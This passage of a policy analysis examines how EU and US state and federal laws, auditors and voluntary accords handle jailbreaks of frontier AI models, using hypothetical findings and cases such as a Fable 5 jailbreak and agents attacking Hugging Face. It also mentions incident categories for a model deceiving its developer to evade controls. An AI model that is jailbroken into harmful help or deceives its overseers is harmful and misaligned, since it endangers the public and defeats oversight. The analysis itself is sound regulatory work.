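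One objection to a legal reporting duty is that a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Security experts raised the same objection to the Cyber Resilience Act in a 2023 open letter, warning that dozens of government agencies could get access to a live database of unpatched flaws and that some governments might use it for spying.

The objection is strong against any scheme that collects working prompts, but CAISI wouldn't need them for most of its work. It could hold descriptions and success rates, while the developer kept the prompts on its own systems and let inspectors see them there. CAISI would need the full method only when other developers couldn't test their models from a description, and it could delete the method afterwards. A description could still help a skilled attacker. But finding B leaves rival firms exposed to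 a weakness that criminals may find independently, and those firms can't defend against a method they don't know about.

A company that has to report the flaws it finds may look less hard for them, especially if it thinks the report will turn up in a lawsuit. Developers seem to worry about being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, although it withdrew its support after a public backlash.

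The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars US courts from accepting as evidence the reports it requires from infrastructure companies, though a plaintiff can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence. Congress could give jailbreak reports the same protection. Reporting a danger would then be safer, but a company's knowledge of the danger could still be used against it, so a company worried about lawsuits could still prefer not to know.

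For that reason, a reporting duty would work badly without a duty to test. If the law also required a minimum amount of testing after each major change, a developer couldn't avoid reports by not looking. A company that reported nothing for a year while UK AISI or outside researchers kept finding jailbreaks in its models would then have to explain why.

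## Laws that already put duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already require the largest AI developers to publish or report some information about dangerous uses of their models. Only the European law expressly requires developers to attack their own models. None of the four laws treats a jailbreak that has caused no harm as a reportable incident, so a company whose testers find an unused universal jailbreak (finding B) can usually choose not to disclose it.

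### The AI Act's four duties

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect health, safety, security or rights across the EU, and could spread as other companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The three American states set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, so the European rules can cover a model that the American ones miss.

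The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the developers of these models four duties.

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks.
- They must assess and reduce any systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", in the wording that Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.
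- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The last duty covers theft and intrusion, so it has little to do with jailbreaks. The duty to do adversarial testing is much more relevant, because a developer can hardly test for misuse without trying to get past the model's refusals. But Article 55 doesn't set a minimum number of testing hours or how often tests must be repeated.

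The European Commission's *Recital 114* is a little more specific. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but create no duties of their own. This one calls for evaluations, especially before a model first goes on sale, by the developer's own staff or independent outsiders, and says developers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". None of the state laws comes this close to requiring continuous self-testing. A developer could still argue that watching how customers use the model is enough, and that it needn't keep inventing new attacks.

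The duty to reduce risks effectively requires developers to fix at least the worst jailbreaks. A company that knew of a reliable way to get its model's help with a biological weapon and did not block it would struggle to show that it had complied. A narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 would probably not count as a systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds detail to Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the article until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Article 55 requires a company that follows neither the Code nor such a standard to show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

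The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the European market. The chapter lists jailbreaking among the pressures that safeguards should withstand. It also calls for companies to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

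- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Finding B could also reach the AI Office through an updated report on the model. A company has to update its report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Whether finding B triggers this duty depends largely on how the company worded the original report. If the company had told the AI Office that its safeguards would stop a novice from getting help with a pathogen, and its testers then beat those safeguards in an afternoon, an update would be hard to avoid. But a company that had predicted universal jailbreaks from the start, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, could reply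 that its case never depended on there being none.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from developers and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also order a company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

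These powers would have made the Fable 5 episode quite different in Europe. American officials had to use export controls, whereas the Commission has a recall power written for AI models. Before using it, the Commission can open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers to fix the problem. The Commission also has a legal right to examine a model, which CAISI lacks.

The AI Office may not have the staff to use that right often. In 2025 the Commission said the whole office had more than 125 people, and many of them work on research funding, innovation policy or other parts of the Act. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff for testing and research alone. The AI Office can hire outside experts, which helps with a single investigation, but routine testing of every covered model would need a much larger team.

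### Who the state laws cover and what companies publish

The three state laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian act in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

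Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. It must cover, among other things, how they decide that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards they apply, and how they use outsiders to check whether the safeguards work. None of the states prescribes a safeguard test, so the company's own promises determine how much testing the law requires. A developer that promises monthly red-teaming breaks the law if it skips a month, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, an attorney general would have trouble proving that anything was missing. Cautious legal departments therefore have a good reason to keep the framework vague.

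New York has tried to limit this problem. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California and Illinois ask only how it "approaches" them. A regulator in New York could object to a vague framework on that basis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the frameworks in New York and California as identical, but they differ in this wording, even though their lists of topics are almost the same.

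Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, so Anthropic and OpenAI already do most of this. Each company's framework determines how big a change must be to require a new report. An update like OpenAI's August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, or a switch to a looser classifier, might therefore require a report at one company but not at another.

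The report must include a way for people to contact the developer. This gives outsiders who find a jailbreak a way to disclose it, but it doesn't require the developer to reply.

All three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban may matter more for jailbreaks than the reporting duty does, although it doesn't apply to a company that stays silent. A company could be penalized, for example, for announcing that nobody had found a universal jailbreak when its own testers had found one that gave real help with a chemical weapon.

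California's SB 53 deliberately asks little of developers. It followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

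Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by leaving an internal investigation unfinished.

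Illinois's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies have the same 72 hours to report, and their reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This only shortens the deadline for incidents the company already has to report.

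| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, enforceable by the Commission from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations (presumption) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
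| Testing for jailbreaks | Adversarial testing | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises, with a yearly audit |
| Normal deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
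| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest that can count as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

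### Illinois's annual audits

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material at the company's premises and take no copies.

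The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would check it only indirectly, by looking at whether the company followed its own framework for responding to incidents. The auditor doesn't have to attempt any jailbreaks. A company with weak safeguards could pass if its framework promised little, and a company with strong safeguards could fail because it missed a test it had promised.

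Still, an auditor would probably see things that no state office sees now. If the framework commits staff to recording and fixing universal jailbreaks, the auditor can ask for those records and compare the dates. This could reveal finding B to an outsider. The public version of the report might leave it out, though, because companies may redact details for public safety or cybersecurity. The state's access to the report is subject to the same redactions.

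### What counts as an incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- there is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- the model itself "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

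The first three require harm. The fourth doesn't, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user deceives the model or keeps pressing until it complies. A jailbreak that has caused no harm therefore fits none of the four.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the second further. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A criminal who directs a jailbroken model through an attack step by step is supervising it, so on a plain reading the attack might not be reportable even if it caused $2 billion in damage.

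The acts' wording about evading a developer's control seems meant for a model that acts against people's instructions, and a jailbroken model is following its user's instructions. If the legislatures had wanted to include jailbreaks, they could easily have said so. A regulator could still argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, because the acts don't define control.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Under the state definition, information still counts towards the risk if another model can provide it, but not if a search engine can. This is sensible, since otherwise every developer could excuse its own model's weakness by pointing to a competitor's.

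These definitions set a very high bar, as the July attack on Hugging Face suggests. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but there are no reports that the attack killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it to California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get round its controls.

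The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. A malfunction or other event involving an AI system counts if it causes, "directly or indirectly", one of four harms: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). One death is enough, and the word "indirectly" leaves room for cases where a human attacker uses the model to cause the harm. But the incident must still lead to one of these harms, so an unused jailbreak doesn't qualify here either.

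Official guidance on this definition is limited. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains it for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models.

### The three findings under these laws

None of the four laws would require anyone to report finding A, the outsider's narrow jailbreak with no known harm. The outsider could send it to a state office, because all three states accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But finding A isn't a critical safety incident, and the offices don't have to review reports from the public.

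European law would put some duties on a developer that made finding B, the unused universal jailbreak, and American law would put almost none. Under the AI Act, the developer would have to document the testing that found the jailbreak and reduce any systemic risk it created. The Commission could ask for the records, and a company that had signed the Code might have to update its report to the AI Office. In the three states, the developer could break the law by lying about the jailbreak or by handling it in a way that its framework forbids, but not just by failing to disclose it.

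California and Illinois protect a developer's employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it. A red-teamer who had found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and whose managers refused to fix it, could well qualify. New York's act has no such protection.

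Finding C is a real attack. Suppose a gang uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In Europe the developer would have to report the death once it had established a link to its model, within ten days if it had signed the Code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act might require a separate report if the model was part of a product it covers. In the three American states the developer would probably have nothing to report, because only one person died and people ran the attack. If the gang had released an autonomous agent that caused more than $1 billion in damage, all three states would expect a report.

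If the gang ran an open-weight model, the state deadlines might never start, because each depends on what the developer discovers or has reason to believe.

### Who reads the reports

These laws require developers, who have most of the knowledge, to do the testing and write up the results. Government officials still have to read those results and decide whether to believe them.

Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the state offices may receive very few incident reports, perhaps none in most years. They will have far more to read if they check developers' frameworks and transparency reports closely. If ten developers each released four models a year, and it took 80 hours to check each model's report against the company's framework and outside evidence, the work would take 3,200 hours a year, or about two full-time people at 1,500 hours each. If the state also wanted 1,000 hours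 of expert testing on each model, it would need about 27 testers. A small office could therefore manage the reading, but it would have to take the companies' test results largely on trust.

California and Illinois have chosen their emergency agencies to read developers' reports. California's Office of Emergency Services normally deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, so it knows how to pass on a warning but has no obvious reason to employ people who can judge a classifier. New York is creating a dedicated office, which will write rules, set fees and publish an annual report, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. None of the three acts sets a minimum number of staff.

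New York and Illinois at least have a way to pay for expertise, because their laws require large developers to cover the cost of administration in proportionate shares. California's act has no such fee. If New York's office cost $2 million a year and eight large developers split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000, a small expense for companies of that size.

The form that companies fill in also covers only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. An official couldn't tell from this which version was affected or how often the attack worked. None of the acts expressly gives the office that receives the form the right to inspect the company's test records or rerun an attack.

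State officials may pass reports to the federal government but don't have to. A serious report could therefore reach CAISI, which has staff who can check it. No state act requires anyone to warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised, combined figures once a year. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

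New York's office could improve on this without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could try to use that power to require reports of universal jailbreaks in dangerous fields, whether or not anyone had used them. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature had already decided which incidents to include. Even so, this is probably the quickest way to create an American duty that covers finding B.

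### Differing state rules

Wiley complains that the RAISE Act "establishes another unique state standard" for AI developers. A company that has an incident now has to work out three sets of reporting deadlines and recipients. It must also register and pay fees in both New York and Illinois, and arrange an audit for one of those states. If 20 more states passed their own versions, developers would have to sort out the differences, using time they could have spent on safeguards.

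Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by contrast, describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere. The texts mostly support this. A company can write one framework with as much detail as New York requires, use the 72-hour deadline everywhere, and send the same incident report to each state. This is a minor burden for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

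The laws may not stay so similar. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and developer, and New York's office can make new rules whenever it sees the need. The similarity also has a drawback, because all three states have copied the same definition of an incident, which doesn't cover unused jailbreaks. If one state had written its own definition, the others might have had a better one to copy.

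California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of their own, and Illinois must designate such a standard if the standard also requires independent audits. The standard can be a guidance document, even if following it is voluntary under federal law. The guidance would then bind any company that chose to comply with it instead of the state's standard, because breaking it would violate the state act.

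### Federal preemption in late 2026

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The National Law Review notes that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025 and that Hochul signed the original RAISE Act within days. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule made under one, or a court decision that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

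Congress has not agreed on such an act, and the same dispute has stalled the draft Great American AI Act. Another bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations of certain models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reports.

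The best federal law for developers would replace the state rules with a single duty of about the same strength. The worst law for jailbreak monitoring would override the state rules without replacing them, which would remove the only binding American rules on frontier developers' safety frameworks. Less would be lost for finding B, because the states don't require anyone to report it, but employees in California and Illinois would lose their protection for speaking up about it. Illinois's auditors might also never start work.

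## Independent auditors between firms and government

The state offices that receive developers' reports can't easily check them, and CAISI is too small to test every model. A third option is for outside auditors to check the developers while the government supervises the auditors. Officials would then judge a handful of auditors rather than dozens of models. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and Congress, California and the companies have proposed or adopted other versions. Most of these schemes require little action when an auditor finds a serious problem.

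### Licensed verifiers in the federal bills

The draft Great American AI Act would create "independent verification organizations", private bodies that CAISI would license to check developers. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The verifier would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little. The verifier would send its reports to CAISI, and state attorneys general could ask for copies.

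*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a verifier seeking a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risks well enough.

The developer would need a verifier but wouldn't have to take its advice, as Transformer points out. The verifier could refer violations of the law to federal or state attorneys general. But if it told a company that its safeguards against biological misuse were weak, the company could still launch the model, provided it had broken no other rule.

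The sponsors prefer private verifiers because they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Private verifiers probably can hire and change test methods faster, and both matter for jailbreaks, but that doesn't explain why a verifier's advice should be optional.

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety parts of the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, a frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a licensed verifier. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the verifier would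 have access to unredacted material and assess the developer at least every six months, and that the developer would face deadlines after each assessment.

The bill also corrects a mistake in the draft, under which a verifier could lose its licence over a failure it had warned about. Under the bill, the verifier would keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

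Verifiers would apply a vaguer standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a universal jailbreak would have to weigh the model's usefulness to, say, medical research against the chance that somebody uses the jailbreak to make a pathogen. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

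Even so, the bill would do more about finding B, the unused universal jailbreak, than any American law now in force. A verifier with unredacted access would probably see the jailbreak in the company's test records and could describe it in its report to the Commerce Department, though perhaps months after the company's testers found it. The bill might also cover more cases like finding C, the real attack, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon", which the state definitions leave out. An attack that a criminal directed with a jailbroken model might therefore be reportable, but only if it caused as much harm as the state laws require.

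Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the verifier model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism is significant because Fathom is the model's main advocate. If Fathom reads the bill correctly, officials could learn of a serious weakness in an AI model's safeguards and have no power to order a repair.

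The bill had not had a hearing by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought the pieces of the original draft could be combined for a vote in December.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to hire one.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Verifiers may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but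 the law doesn't require them to report what they found at any particular company.

An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have set up a state commission on AI safety and had some audits measure models against an "advanced safety standard". The signed law has neither. Its main incentive for companies to hire a verifier is that an audit that met a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

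Under AB 1405, anyone who joins the market from January 2029 to sell or conduct audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law must be on a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit. Running the register could be fairly expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, as much as Congress gives CAISI.

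Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws, according to MLex (2026), although OpenAI would prefer Congress to require the assessments and set uniform rules on assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. The laws would be much more useful alongside such a requirement, because without one, the companies most likely to order an audit in California are those that expect to pass.

### Federally funded research centres

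The Federation of American Scientists proposes assessors that take no money from developers. The federal government already sponsors research centres run by universities and non-profits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. The Pentagon would name some of these centres as assessors for the pre-release review. The NSA's director now both helps set the threshold for that review and decides which models pass it. Under the proposal, agencies with security clearance would keep the final decision.

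The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so a developer couldn't win them over by promising future contracts. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation admits that another step would take time and money, but considers both manageable for these reasons.

The centres would be less independent of the government, because they rely on the Pentagon for much of their work and the Pentagon wants the most capable models for itself. A centre might be reluctant to criticise a model that its sponsor was about to buy, or to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. The proposal also deals with assessing hacking capability before release, so it would have to be extended to safeguards and later updates to do much about jailbreaks. Extending it seems worthwhile, because the same institute at Carnegie Mellon already runs CERT/CC, which coordinates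 responses to software flaws.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check the controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement.

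Under the accord, an outside assessor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A weak classifier can operate as its designers intended, so an assessor who read the accord narrowly could confirm that the classifier was switched on without ever trying to get past it.

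Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. The outside assessors report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. This might help in a company where the safety staff have trouble getting the chief executive's attention. But nobody outside the company has to be told about a bad result. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

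The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Companies that have publicly agreed to outside assessment would find it harder to argue later that requiring it by law was unworkable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could be much better placed than a visiting auditor to notice a jailbreak. An evaluator who sits in on the red team's meetings might hear of finding B on the day the team makes it, and could also see whether managers shorten a test to meet a launch date.

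But an evaluator who spends months with the same colleagues may come to see the problems as they do. The pledges aren't legally binding, so each company can decide which evaluators to admit, what they may read and when they have to leave. The most important term for jailbreaks is whether the evaluator may tell CAISI about a serious finding without the company's permission. An evaluator who needs permission is closer to a well-informed consultant than to an independent auditor.

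The table compares the designs. The federal bills share a row because they differ mainly in which companies they cover.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Access | Who sees the findings | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bills | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Sufficient (draft) or unredacted (FRONTIER Act) | Commerce Department; state attorneys general on request | Possible referral of violations; no duty to take advice under the draft |
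| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Whatever the two sides agree | Developer | Nothing automatic |
| Research centres | Federal government | Pentagon | Whatever the voluntary review allows | Federal agencies | Agencies decide |
| White House accord | Presumably the developer | Developer | Left to the developer | Board committee | Developer is expected to fix the problem |
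| Embedded evaluators | Left to the developer | Developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

### How the FAA delegates checks on aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated some of its checking for decades. It has to approve each new aircraft design, but it lets large manufacturers set up units of their own employees to do much of the work on its behalf. These employees, whom the manufacturer pays, review designs and test results and decide whether parts of the aircraft meet the FAA's rules.

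The FAA delegates certification work to the manufacturer's engineers because they know the aircraft best and because the agency could not hire enough people to replace them. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

He spoke after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. For example, Boeing didn't tell the FAA that in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic.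 Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of safety concerns and didn't pass them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own engineers did not fully understand it until after the first crash. The House committee reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. However, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it.

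Congress took roughly that view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, protected those employees' right to speak to the FAA directly, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate decisions on certain new and critical design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them. In 2024 an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing's reorganised unit left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate.

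### What the comparison shows about AI auditors

The reason for delegating is much the same in both industries. CAISI has tens of employees, and the developers know their own models best. The failures inside Boeing could also happen at an AI company. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak a week before launch may face the same kind of pressure not to make trouble as the engineers who knew about the pilot's slow response.

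MCAS also shows the danger of approving one version of a system and flying another. If a verifier assesses a model in January and the developer loosens a classifier in March, the approval no longer describes what customers use. An assessment every six months would eventually catch the change, but it would be better to require developers to tell the verifier about major changes immediately.

AI auditors should find it easier than Boeing's representatives to give bad news, because they would not be the developer's employees. But they would know less about the product they were assessing. A Boeing engineer in the unit might have worked on the aircraft for ten years, while an auditor might get a few weeks with a model that even its developer only partly understands.

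The main difference is that the FAA delegates a power it has. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA approves the design, so a refusal has an immediate effect. AI models don't need approval from any American agency, so neither an auditor nor CAISI could stop a launch by refusing to sign. The FAA also has detailed rules for its delegates to apply, including limits on the probability of a catastrophic failure. There is no agreed standard for how many hours a model's safeguards should withstand attack by an expert, so a verifier would largely have to set its own.

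AI developers also face opponents, which aircraft makers usually don't. An attacker who fails with one jailbreak will try another. Aviation engineers can estimate how often a part will fail from thousands of hours of use, but the success rate of jailbreaks can jump as soon as somebody publishes a new method. An auditor's certificate would therefore go out of date much faster than an aircraft's. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, and independent investigators examine them, whereas a jailbreak that helps somebody plan an attack may leave no trace outside the developer's logs.

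The rule on new design features would transfer well to AI. Auditors could do the routine work, such as checking records and rerunning known jailbreaks, while CAISI examined anything new and critical, such as the first model with a new kind of classifier or a large increase in hacking ability. CAISI's testers would then keep enough practical knowledge to tell a good audit from a bad one. The FAA lost track of MCAS even though it had many more experts than CAISI has.

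### Finding enough auditors

MLex reports that BSA, which represents software companies, objected that California was creating an audit regime before the infrastructure to support it existed. Even Fathom agrees that the field is small. Its Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that a few independent labs are making progress but that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs.

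Auditing may not require many people. Suppose eight developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes six testers three months. That is 288 person-months a year, or 24 full-time testers. UK AISI alone has more than four times as many technical staff. But these testers would have to be skilled enough to break the best safeguards in the industry, and the developers, CAISI and UK AISI all want to hire the same people. Private verifiers could at least pay them more than a government agency can, since the developers would cover the cost.

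Accounting firms could supply many more auditors. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions, because another state board already regulates them. Accountants are good at comparing records with promises, which is most of what the Illinois audit involves, but few of them can write a jailbreak. An accountant could have found every record in order at Anthropic in June without learning that Amazon's method would work. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to list their subcontractors and the assessors' technical qualifications. A simpler rule would require every assessment to include an attempt to get past the model's safeguards, with the hours spent and the results in the report.

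More states are likely to add to the demand. Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing, and an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If several states require audits before there are enough people to do them well, companies will probably get cheap, shallow ones, and it may be hard to raise the standard afterwards.

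### Keeping auditors independent

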